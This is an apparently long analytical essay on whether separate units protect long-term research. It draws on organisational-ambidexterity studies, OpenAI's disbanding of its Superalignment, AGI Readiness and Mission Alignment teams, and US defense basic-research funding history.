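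Gibson and Birkinshaw's study is now the standard evidence for contextual ambidexterity. They found that units which scored well on both qualities also rated their own performance highly, and they learned from interviews that the successful units had developed those qualities in quite different ways. They did not compare companies that separated the work with companies that left it to individuals.

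Junni, Sarala and colleagues (2013) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance*, and found that the link between ambidexterity and performance depended heavily on context and research method. The link was stronger outside manufacturing and at higher levels of analysis, such as whole firms. It was also stronger when researchers measured performance by asking people for their impressions, collected all their data at one time, or combined several methods.

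Kerry (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, gives the overall correlation from that meta-analysis, after statistical corrections, as only 0.06, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in performance between firms. The effect may be much larger than this average in some settings, possibly including AI companies, which are not manufacturers. But the dependence on impressions is what one would expect if some of the published effect came from contented managers rating everything highly.

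### How separation worked in 230 firms

In *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009) tested whether separate units help a company do both kinds of work, which is the more useful question for dividing safety teams. They also examined how separation might have this effect. They wrote to the executive directors of 4,000 randomly chosen private firms with at least 25 employees. In 2005, 452 directors answered questions about their firm's structure and the connections between its parts. A year later, 230 of them answered a second survey about innovation. Half of the firms in the final sample were manufacturers, and the average firm had about 520 employees.

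Directors scored structural differentiation, the degree of separation, by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements. One statement is very close to division by horizon, describing a firm in which each unit concentrates on either near-term or long-term work. The others covered separations such as innovation from production and line departments from staff departments. Jansen and colleagues combined all six into one score, so the study can't isolate the effect of dividing work by time.

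Jansen and colleagues measured ambidexterity by adding a firm's score for exploratory innovation, such as selling products completely new to the firm, to its score for exploitative innovation, such as making small adjustments to existing products. A firm that scored 7 for exploitation and 2 for exploration would therefore get the same total as one that scored 4.5 for each, even though the first firm does almost no exploration. They got similar results when they repeated the tests with the two scores multiplied, which penalizes imbalance (the first firm would score 14 and the second about 20).

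Firms with more separation were also more ambidextrous. After controlling for size, age, industry and a few other differences between firms, a firm one standard deviation higher on separation scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on ambidexterity, on average. That is about a third of a point on a scale that runs to 14, where the average firm scored 9.57.

Jansen and colleagues proposed four integration mechanisms that could explain this:

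- Senior-team social integration, meaning that top managers get along, support one another and don't compete much.
- Senior-team contingency rewards, meaning that top managers' variable pay depends on how the whole firm performs.
- Cross-functional interfaces, such as job rotation, temporary workgroups and teams drawn from several departments.
- Connectedness, meaning that employees throughout the firm find it easy to talk to one another informally.

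A mechanism can explain part of the effect only if firms with more separation have more of that mechanism and, among firms with the same degree of separation, those with more of the mechanism are more ambidextrous. The table gives a coefficient for each of these two relationships. The last column gives their product, which is the part of the 0.23 due to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Separation to mechanism | Mechanism to ambidexterity | Product |
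|---|---|---|---|
| Senior-team social integration | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cross-functional interfaces | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Senior-team contingency rewards | 0.30 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.02 |
| Connectedness | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Social integration and cross-functional interfaces passed both tests. Contingency rewards failed because firms that gave them to top managers were not noticeably more ambidextrous. This result is hard to reconcile with the case studies, since USA Today and Ciba Vision had both introduced such rewards and O'Reilly and Tushman treated them as part of what made the approach work. Jansen and colleagues suggested that a shared bonus may give executives a common interest without getting them to settle their conflicts.

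Connectedness failed for the opposite reason. Firms where people talked easily were more ambidextrous, but firms with more separation didn't have more of this talk. A company therefore can't assume that informal contact will develop between separate units. These results suggest it would do better to set up formal links for ordinary staff and rely on personal relationships mainly among senior leaders.

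With all four mechanisms in the calculation, the coefficient for separation dropped from 0.23 to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Jansen and colleagues concluded that separation works indirectly, through the two mechanisms that passed, and a further test with a different statistical method supported this. Their conclusion slightly overstates the evidence, because those two mechanisms account for only about 0.08 of the 0.23, roughly a third. The remaining 0.11 is nearly half of the original association, and an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from zero in a survey of 230 firms. Separation may well have some direct benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

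Jansen and colleagues tested whether separation went with a larger gain in well-integrated firms than in poorly integrated ones, and found no significant evidence that it did. This result doesn't support the lesson many people draw from this literature, that separation helps only when a company also has good integration. The study fits a more modest claim, that firms with separate units also tend to build connections, and that firms with more connections tend to do more of both kinds of innovation. The connections may be just as useful to a company with one undivided team.

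The surveys can't show what caused what. Directors reported the separation of units and the mechanisms connecting them at the same time, so firms might have built the mechanisms before separating the units, or capable managers might have done both. Asking about innovation a year later helps somewhat, but without innovation scores from 2005 nobody can tell whether these firms had become more ambidextrous or had been so all along. The same director usually answered both surveys, although colleagues at a minority of the firms gave similar answers.

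Ten years later, the meta-analysis *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) pooled 114 studies of 33,492 organizations. It found that separation helps firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, and helps more in high-technology settings. Service firms, however, benefited from avoiding it. A company that sells access to an AI model is arguably both a high-technology firm and a service firm, so these averages don't settle which structure it should prefer. Chehab and Liu (2025) wrote that it was still unclear whether firms perform better when they balance the two activities across units or within each unit.

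### Whether the findings carry over to AI safety

Together, these studies provide moderate support for separate units with strong links to the rest of the company, and very little support for isolated units. Whether this holds for safety teams depends on whether they share the conditions that made separation work in business.

Lawrence and Lorsch's premise applies to AI safety teams more clearly than the later premises do. Product safety and long-term research get feedback at different speeds, so their staff need different habits, and a separate team protects those habits from the pressures of the next release.

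Once a new business unit has customers, executives can judge it by its sales, which can eventually fund it. Curley could see that USAToday.com was growing too slowly and reorganize it. A long-term safety team may work for years without any comparable signal, because the systems it is preparing for don't exist yet. It can test models trained to misbehave, but its own researchers design many of those tests, and success on them is weaker evidence than a sale. An executive who sees no results therefore can't easily tell whether the team is bad, is good but in the wrong structure, or is good but needs three more years.

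Because it has no customers, a long-term safety team also never becomes self-supporting. Ciba Vision's conventional lenses paid for the new ones until the new ones could earn money. A safety team always depends on the rest of the company for funding, so whatever protects its budget has to survive changes of leadership and bad quarters long after a successful business unit could have supported itself.

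A business unit can also take its own product to market, whereas safety research counts only if the people who build and release the models adopt it, so isolation does more harm to a safety team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team with no links to model developers has a 30% chance of solving some problem, because nothing interrupts it, but developers would use the solution only half the time. The research then has a 15% chance of making a model safer. A team spread among the developers has a 20% chance of solving the problem, but developers would adopt its solution 80% of the time, which gives 16%. If the separate team had good enough links to raise adoption to 70%, its chance of making a model safer would be 21%. A defender of separation therefore has to show that the gain from better research isn't cancelled by a proportionate drop in adoption.

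This makes Jansen and colleagues' finding about cross-functional interfaces more relevant to safety than to the firms they surveyed. An engineer who has worked on both teams is likely to know what a method would cost to run and whether a model developer could fit it into the next training run.

Their other successful mechanism, social integration among senior managers, is harder to apply to safety teams. The survey measured it partly by whether senior managers were "quick to defend each other from criticism by outsiders." That may help executives divide money between an old product and a new one, since both are supposed to make a profit. But safety sometimes requires one executive to tell the others that a launch should wait, which could be harder in a senior team that prizes getting along. Jansen and colleagues expected good relations to encourage open debate, and perhaps they do, but the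 survey questions didn't measure debate.

The outcomes also differ. The studies measured sales growth, innovation and managers' opinions of performance, and none counted accidents avoided. A company can raise its average rate of innovation while one serious problem goes unnoticed between two units. At a newspaper that problem might be a missed advertising market, and at an AI company it might be a dangerous ability that each safety team assumed the other was testing for. The studies therefore provide some evidence about crowding out but almost none about whether every risk has an owner, even if they show a strong benefit from ambidexterity.

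USA Today kept its online service separate for about five years before reconnecting it, and Ciba Vision's new units launched their main products over a similar period, whereas OpenAI's schedule for all of Superalignment was four years. If an ability that a company expected in several years appears in its next model, the long-term team's research becomes urgent product work within a few months, and the people who understand it are outside the product unit. The research on ambidexterity gives little guidance on timing. *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies, starts from the observation that researchers have handled time in so many ways that its influence is unclear.

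A fast-moving company could redraw the boundary between its teams whenever the technology changes, combining structural and sequential ambidexterity. That requires someone to notice that a distant risk has become a current one. Curley and Bradley could see from their sales and their competitors that the old arrangement had stopped working. An AI company would have to find out from its own tests, and it would need to have assigned someone to run them before the risk appeared.

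## What happened to OpenAI's long-term safety teams

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on issues beyond its next release. Superalignment researched technical ways to control superhuman systems, AGI Readiness examined whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, and Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated purpose among staff and the public. In ordinary firms, separate units have tended to do well when they had strong links to senior management and badly when they didn't. The three closures offer only limited evidence of whether this is also true at an AI company, because the teams did very different jobs and only Superalignment depended on large amounts of computing power.

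### The wording of the 20% pledge

OpenAI gave Superalignment four years to solve its problem and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power). This looked like a ring-fenced budget, which a company may spend only on a stated purpose. But OpenAI didn't explain how it would calculate the 20% or when the team would get it.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said nobody told the team which schedule applied. The source gave three possibilities, shown here as shares of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

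| Possible schedule | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full share every year | 20% | 20% each | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 5% | 5% each | 5% |
| Mostly at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% each | 14–17% |

OpenAI closed the team before the end of the first year. Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. That is a broken promise under the first schedule, but under the last one, a team getting 2% would have been on schedule when it closed.

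The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. If the total had quadrupled, the full 20% would have equaled 5% of the new total.

OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted relevant work elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. Kahn's sources described only what the Superalignment team received.

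### What Superalignment received

In practice, the team got its computing power from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for extra "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

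The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, as a stand-in for people controlling a superhuman system. But one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

When executives set budgets each quarter, they weigh each request against whatever is urgent at the time, which can crowd out long-term work. The pledge could have protected the team only if OpenAI had set aside the team's share before the quarterly budget discussions began.

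Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. Altman returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until the following May. One source said instead that the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts could be right, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November.

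According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Superalignment had started as a separate unit led by a cofounder and board member. After November it was closer to the four independent teams without senior support in O'Reilly and Tushman's study, all of which failed.

### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

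Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team, a little over ten months into its four-year project, and would reassign them.

Leike explained the resignation in a series of posts on May 17. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike also wrote of disagreeing with the leadership over the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking ..." (quoted in Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

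In an October 2025 deposition quoted by Calcalist, Sutskever gave a different kind of reason for leaving, saying he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a move away from theoretical work on future models and toward testing the models OpenAI was developing.

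Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, made up partly of board members and including Altman, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Morris misleadingly describes it as a new team with the same job as the old one, but a committee that reviews decisions doesn't do research on supervising superhuman systems.

Fortune (2024) reported in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit earlier that year after losing trust in the leadership. He described people as "individually giving up" and did not think the departures were coordinated.

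### AGI Readiness and Brundage's account

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team at the same time. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and politics, reproduced Brundage's farewell message and quoted a longer essay.

Brundage's account is much friendlier than Leike's. Brundage expected to have more impact, independence and freedom to publish outside the company, and wanted to work on issues that affect the whole industry. Brundage wrote that some limits on what a company's researchers can publish were reasonable, "but for me the constraints have become too much." Brundage had also already told executives and the board much of what OpenAI needed to do. OpenAI offered to support Brundage's future work, and in the farewell message Brundage encouraged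 colleagues to stay and speak up.

The essay also said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he treated it as a separate question from whether they were on track to be ready in time. The newsletter's author suspected that Brundage was withholding stronger criticism to avoid scaring safety-minded people away from OpenAI. This is possible but speculative, and the complaint about publishing is specific enough to take at face value.

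Brundage's complaint only partly fits the usual account, in which products take resources from research. A team that advises on readiness needs people and the freedom to say what they think more than it needs computing power. A company could therefore fund such a team generously and still make the work not worth doing by restricting what its members can say.

OpenAI moved the team's economic researchers under its new chief economist and distributed everyone else among other teams. Brundage was working with a colleague, Joshua Achiam, to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building.

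### Mission Alignment

Altman had announced Achiam's team on September 25, 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees when it closed and existed to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix describes the team's job as explaining the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and making sure the company's internal operations fit the mission.

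In February 2026, news came out that OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team and transferred all seven members. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and wrote in a blog post that his new job would support the same mission "by studying how the world will change". OpenAI therefore presented the mission as continuing without the team. Any AGI Readiness projects still running at Mission Alignment now needed their third team in about sixteen months.

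This case is the weakest of the three as evidence on whether separate units protect long-term research, because the team mostly handled communication and internal advice. It is still relevant because, when a launch is due, a company can easily do without people who ask whether it is following its mission.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

In spring 2026, several people described OpenAI's safety staffing under oath. Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that the judge told the lawyers beforehand that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, so the verdict did not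 settle how OpenAI had treated its safety teams.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI came to focus less on research and more on commercial products while she was there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI gave members of the team the chance to find other jobs in the company. About half of them left, according to an account of her testimony on the website SarkariForms.

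In The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member, lists groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy, along with teams that carry out investigations. He also says that other teams are doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

Campbell and Kolter can both be right. A company can lose half of one team and still have 200 people working on safety, especially if it is growing fast. But Kolter's total covers everything from guardrails on current products to alignment research, so we can't tell from it how many people are preparing for systems beyond the next few releases.

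Both witnesses also had reasons for their views. Campbell had lost a team she believed in, and Kolter had overseen safety at the company being sued. The best public evidence on computing power is still Leike's posts and Kahn's anonymous sources, none of it sworn. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. At the time, the company required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticized it, though Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the terms. So if people who left before then stayed silent, that is poor evidence that they were content.

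### Four explanations for the closures

Products may have crowded out long-term work, as Leike and Campbell believed. Superalignment may have ended because of the conflict of November 2023. OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about how AI would progress. Or they may simply have been reorganizing a company that had grown from about 770 employees to 1,700 in the year before AGI Readiness closed. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about what happened next.

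| Explanation | Staff | Computing power | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out by products | Long-term researchers move to product work or leave | Falls for long-term work, whoever leads it | Less on future systems |
| Leadership conflict | Losses mainly among people close to Sutskever | Falls after November 2023, then recovers under a leader whom executives trust | Resumes after a gap |
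| Changed view of progress | Researchers stay in alignment but study current models | Holds up, but shifts to testing models in development | As much as before, on different subjects |
| Ordinary reorganization | Most people stay and keep their projects | Follows the projects to their new teams | Same subjects, often the same authors |

Mission Alignment's closure looks like an ordinary reorganization, since all seven people moved to other teams. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* also considered a favorable view of Superalignment's closure, that its researchers might do better inside the main research organization. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), Google and Meta had also dispersed safety or responsibility teams, arguing that this work should take place throughout a company. But a routine reorganization shouldn't cause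 a team to lose half its people, as happened at AGI Readiness, or follow months of refused requests for computing power.

Staff losses are weak evidence of motive, though. A researcher might quit because products had taken priority, because a trusted leader had left, or because the company now favored a different kind of research. OpenAI could have offered everyone a comparable job in good faith and still lost them.

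The leadership conflict can at most explain the closure of Superalignment. Brundage was one of the first employees to sign the letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023, and Altman personally announced Achiam's appointment. It is hard to see why a dispute with Sutskever would have led OpenAI to close Brundage's and Achiam's teams.

Even for Superalignment, an early shortage of computing power doesn't rule out the conflict as a cause. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he was already considering it when OpenAI announced the team with him as co-leader. However, the conflict could have affected the budget only if the executives who set the budget knew about it.

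OpenAI may have closed the Superalignment team because its view of AI progress had changed. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike gives this explanation some support, and it fits OpenAI's policy of learning from each release. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* went further and asked whether OpenAI had overestimated the risk of AGI. But OpenAI had already said, when it announced the team, that researchers could study many of these problems on existing models, so the change was one of emphasis. Altman and Brockman also gave their view after the team had closed, so it may have been the reason for the decision or a later justification.

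The refused requests for chips are better evidence of crowding out than anyone's opinion of OpenAI's culture, because they are specific events that several people described. The refusals show that executives repeatedly thought some other use of the chips was more important, but not what that use was. If the chips went to ChatGPT, products crowded out long-term work. If they went to training the next model, research on making AI more capable crowded it out, and a promise to separate safety from product work would not have helped.

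Predictions about published research are the easiest of the three kinds for outsiders to check. They can follow Superalignment's researchers and compare the subjects of their papers before and after May 2024. Papers often appear months after the work is done, so papers from that summer may report the old team's work. And if OpenAI had become stricter about publication, as Brundage's complaint suggests, a drop in papers could reflect more cautious reviewers rather than less research. Kolter's statement that other teams continued "some" of the research is compatible with all four explanations.

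Quarterly figures for each team's computing power from July 2023 onward would help most to settle the question, but only OpenAI has them. They would show whether Superalignment's share fell in November or was small all along, and whether the chips later went to other alignment research.

I don't think this evidence supports a single explanation for all three teams. Crowding out, made worse by Sutskever's departure, is the most plausible explanation for what happened to Superalignment, while reorganization is enough to explain what happened to Mission Alignment. AGI Readiness is harder to explain because its leader's main complaint was about publishing.

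### Teams that ended with their leaders

All three teams closed when their leaders left or changed jobs. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment within days of losing Sutskever and Leike, AGI Readiness when Brundage resigned, and Mission Alignment as Achiam became chief futurist. These changes may not have caused the closures, since a leader may leave on learning that a team has no future. But OpenAI didn't appoint a successor to keep any of the three teams going.

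It did so at Preparedness, the team that tested new models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI reassigned its first head, Mądry, in July 2024, and the second, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025, as Obsolete reported. By then a spokesperson was describing the work as distributed across several teams, yet Kolter still named Preparedness as one of the company's safety groups in 2026. (That August, OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).)

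Preparedness probably lasted longer partly because OpenAI's published framework called for the team's evaluations before the company could release a model. If OpenAI had closed the team, someone else would have had to run those tests before the next launch. Nothing that OpenAI planned to sell in 2024 depended on Superalignment's results.

Separating Superalignment from other teams did make OpenAI's promise to it visible. The team had a name and two well-known leaders, and the promise included a number, so a journalist could ask whether the team had received what the company promised, and former members could answer. OpenAI's safety commitments were often much harder to follow. One former employee told Obsolete that they had found it hard to tell, even while working there, what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible.

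The same separation made the team easy to end, because OpenAI only had to reassign about 25 people. If OpenAI had spread those researchers across the company from the start, executives would have had to cut their work one project at a time, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it. OpenAI never tried both arrangements under the same pressures, so we can't tell from its record whether more of the research would have survived that way.

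## Long-term defense research under near-term pressure

OpenAI's record covers three teams and less than three years. The US Department of Defense has classified its research by how close it is to practical use since the 1960s, and Congress approves the funding every year, so outsiders can track what happened to the long-term research. The armed services always have urgent needs, but the department also pays for research that may not help them for decades. Because universities do most of its basic research, the department is a closer comparison for budgets than for staffing.

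### The 6.1 to 6.3 categories

Defense budget documents label research and development with codes from 6.1 to 6.8, which Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists. The first three make up the science and technology budget:

- 6.1, basic research, seeks fundamental knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind".
- 6.2, applied research, looks for ways to meet a recognized and specific need.
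- 6.3, advanced technology development, builds components and combines them into prototypes for trials.

GPS shows how the three categories connect. Defense money paid for decades of research in atomic physics, which led to the very accurate clocks that GPS depends on. The atomic physics would count as 6.1, work on a clock for navigation as 6.2, and a prototype clock for trials as 6.3.

The remaining codes cover full development, management, software pilots and upgrades. In the 2025 fiscal year, codes 6.1 to 6.3 together received $18.9 billion, or 13% of research and development money. Upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production received $51.8 billion.

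A code describes a project's purpose but doesn't set a date for results. Several senior managers told the committee behind the National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) that the codes are mainly a bookkeeping device, and many university researchers said they didn't know whether 6.1 or 6.2 money paid for their work.

Near-term pressure can therefore reduce long-term research in two ways. Congress or the department can cut the 6.1 budget, or managers can keep the budget the same size and fill it with projects closer to use. Unlike a cut, this shift is visible only to people who read the grants.

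### Hindsight, TRACES and the length of the look-back

In the 1960s, the Defense Department started Project Hindsight to find out what its research had produced. Teams of scientists and engineers analyzed about twenty weapons systems and traced the advances that had made each one possible. Of the roughly 700 advances they found, about nine in ten were in technology. The rest were in science, and nearly all of those came from research aimed at a known problem. Research done purely to extend knowledge accounted for well under 1% of the total.

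Sherwin and Isenson, in *Project Hindsight*, compared weapons with their predecessors from 10 to 20 years earlier. The newer weapons were better because of many small innovations working together, and only 10% of those innovations existed when engineers designed the older ones. By this account, the useful work was recent and practical.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, answered in 1968 with TRACES, a study that followed five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the electron microscope, back through about 50 years of research. About 70% of the key events were basic research with no product in view, and most of those happened 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

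Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War, a period of about 20 years. But its own data showed that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more. The study would therefore have missed much of the undirected research that mattered.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose an innovation rests on ten basic discoveries, mostly old, and ten technical steps, mostly recent. Three investigators study it but look back over different periods.

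| Look-back | Basic discoveries found | Technical steps found | Basic research's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 20 years | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 50 years | 10 | 10 | 50% |

All three counts are accurate, but the first investigator would probably advise cutting basic research and the third would probably defend it.

The look-back doesn't explain everything. TRACES chose innovations with deep scientific roots, and each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. In many of Hindsight's weapons the number of advances was already falling off more than five years before development began, so a longer look-back might have added fewer than TRACES would suggest. (Each team had only about three months per weapon, though, and older contributions are harder to trace.)

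Another weakness of long look-backs is that a study that goes back far enough will always find some old science behind a device, because almost every device depends on some. TRACES showed that the physics and chemistry of the 1920s and 1930s had proved useful by the 1960s, but it couldn't show that another dollar of basic research in 1968 would prove useful too.

Executives who judge a long-term safety team after a year or two are using a much shorter look-back than Hindsight's.

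### The Mansfield Amendment

In late 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule took its name from Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. Critics of undirected research could cite figures from Project Hindsight, but Mansfield argued instead that civilian agencies should pay for basic science so that universities would depend less on the military.

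A separate budget category did not prevent this, because Congress kept the category but changed the test for what could go in it. The new test was nearly the opposite of the later definition of 6.1, which excludes research with a specific use in mind. Under the 1969 law, a physicist could satisfy the test by naming a military use.

Congress softened the wording a year later, requiring only that research have a potential relationship to a military function in the opinion of the secretary of defense. The strict version had been law for only one budget year, but researchers kept blaming it long afterward for making program managers cautious. This is plausible, since a manager who once had to justify every grant to Congress may keep choosing grants that are easy to justify, but it is hard to measure.

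### DARPA and the computer scientists

President Eisenhower set up the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It funds research done by others. Its program managers, who usually come from industry or universities for a few years, pick projects and can start or stop them quickly. The agency is separate from the armed services so that it can back ideas they would not. The early computing research it funded led to the forerunner of the internet.

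In the early 2000s, university computer scientists complained that DARPA was abandoning long-term research. The House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005) records their complaints and the agency's reply. The researchers objected to more secrecy, limits on foreign students, and reviews every 12 to 18 months that decided whether a project would continue. They also pointed out that between 2001 and 2004, DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million, while its funding for universities within that total fell from $214 million to $123 million.

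DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, denied any decision to move away from long-term research and gave four reasons for the fall. Work on high-performance computing had moved from research to building machines, which companies do. Tools from the intelligent software program had gone into military applications. More of the work on information assurance, or computer security, had become classified. Congress had ended a program on terrorist threats over privacy concerns. DARPA's figures can be used to check how much of the fall these changes explain.

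| University computer science funding from DARPA | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million |
| Intelligent software | $28 million | $8 million |
| Information assurance | $20 million | $4 million |
| Terrorist threats | $11 million | none |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | $88 million | $97 million |
| Total | $214 million | $123 million |

The four areas account for the entire fall, and funding for everything else grew by about a tenth, so Tether's explanation is arithmetically correct. But it doesn't rebut the computer scientists, who argued that programs always mature and that there was basic research to do in newer areas. About $100 million of university work ended or moved elsewhere, and only about $9 million of other university work replaced it.

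Long-term work can shrink this way without anyone deciding to shrink it, since each program may end for a good reason. Tether also complained that the critics never identified the research that was not being done. The challenge was fair but very hard to meet, because a project nobody started leaves no evidence of what it would have found.

Tether's broader defense was that DARPA's 6.1 budget had more than tripled, from $54.9 million in 1999 to $169.9 million in 2005, and that universities were getting a larger share of it. This was also true, but universities received almost four times as much from DARPA's 6.2 and 6.3 budgets as from 6.1, so a whole discipline could lose money even as the 6.1 budget grew.

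The agency also said it supported research across disciplines and had never promised any one field a fixed amount. In Tether's view, computer scientists felt entitled to the funding they were used to. Some of them replied that DARPA had kept paying for open-ended computing research during the Vietnam War, so the war in Iraq was no excuse. That comparison leaves out the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed during the Vietnam War.

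The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, sided with the researchers and called the status quo "simply unacceptable". Neither side had measured how much of the work, under any code, was long-term, which was the point in dispute. Tether left in 2009. DARPA still had its own place in the defense budget in 2026, outside the accounts of the individual services.

### Two reviews of the same money

Congress had already asked the National Research Council whether the services were spending 6.1 money on something else. AIP (2005) reported that Congress ordered the review in the defense authorization act for 2004 and that Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, chaired the 16-member committee. Three years after that review, the Pentagon's research director put a broader question about basic research to JASON, a group of senior academic scientists who advise on defense. JASON's answer, *S&T for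 National Security* (2009), was much harsher than the Council's.

| | National Research Council, 2005 | JASON, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 140 interviews at seven defense organizations and 14 universities, plus documents | Summaries of 258 Air Force grants, Army program lists, talks with officials and members' own experience |
| Had 6.1 money gone to applied work? | Not in significant amounts | Yes, in a substantial number of cases |
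| The definition of basic research | Change it to allow for possible uses | Enforce it, perhaps with a yearly certificate to the secretary of defense |
| Managing 6.1 together with 6.2 | No reason to prefer one arrangement | Bad practice, because 6.1 gets less attention |

The reviews disagreed partly because they used different tests. JASON held the services to the literal definition, under which a researcher with an application in mind isn't doing basic research. The National Research Council thought this absurd, since scientists often discover something fundamental while working toward a use. It proposed asking whether the results could have "broad, rather than specific, application". A project on catalysts for fuel cells could easily pass the Council's test and fail JASON's.

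The literal definition was also hard to apply. JASON's members, who had similar backgrounds, all went through the same list of Air Force grants, judging largely by titles such as "Navigation of SUAVs via Power Lines" (SUAVs are small drones). Their estimates of the share that was not basic research ranged from 25% to 81%, or about 65 to 209 grants. Even the lowest estimate is far above the National Research Council's "small percentage", but the range is too wide to support an exact figure.

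JASON's evidence on the Army is even weaker. Of roughly $500 million in the Army's 6.1 budget, JASON could readily identify only $42 million as basic research. It conceded that other items probably included some too, so the figure reflects how the Army kept its records more than how much basic research it funded.

In a memo released with the report, the Pentagon pointed out that the study was too short to assess data on more than 5,000 grants. PCAST's presentation *S & T For National Security* confirms that JASON collected no systematic data and relied mostly on the experience of 25 members. The National Research Council had no statistical sample either, and it spoke mainly to people who managed or received the money, who had some reason to say it was well spent.

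The two reviews agreed on the direction of change. The National Research Council found "significant pressure" to focus basic research on specific needs, and less of what it called unfettered exploration. It wrote that "we are eating our proverbial seed corn." It also found that between 1993 and 2004 the 6.1 budget had lost about 10% of its value using the Pentagon's own measure of inflation, 18% using consumer prices and 27% using the costs of higher education. The last measure is probably the most relevant for the majority of the money, which went to universities.

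JASON obtained a program manager's description of how drift happens. The manager asked researchers for a short proposal and circulated it in search of a "customer" in the service, without which the project could not get funding. Research that no current office wanted therefore had no chance, even though nobody broke a rule or moved money between budget codes.

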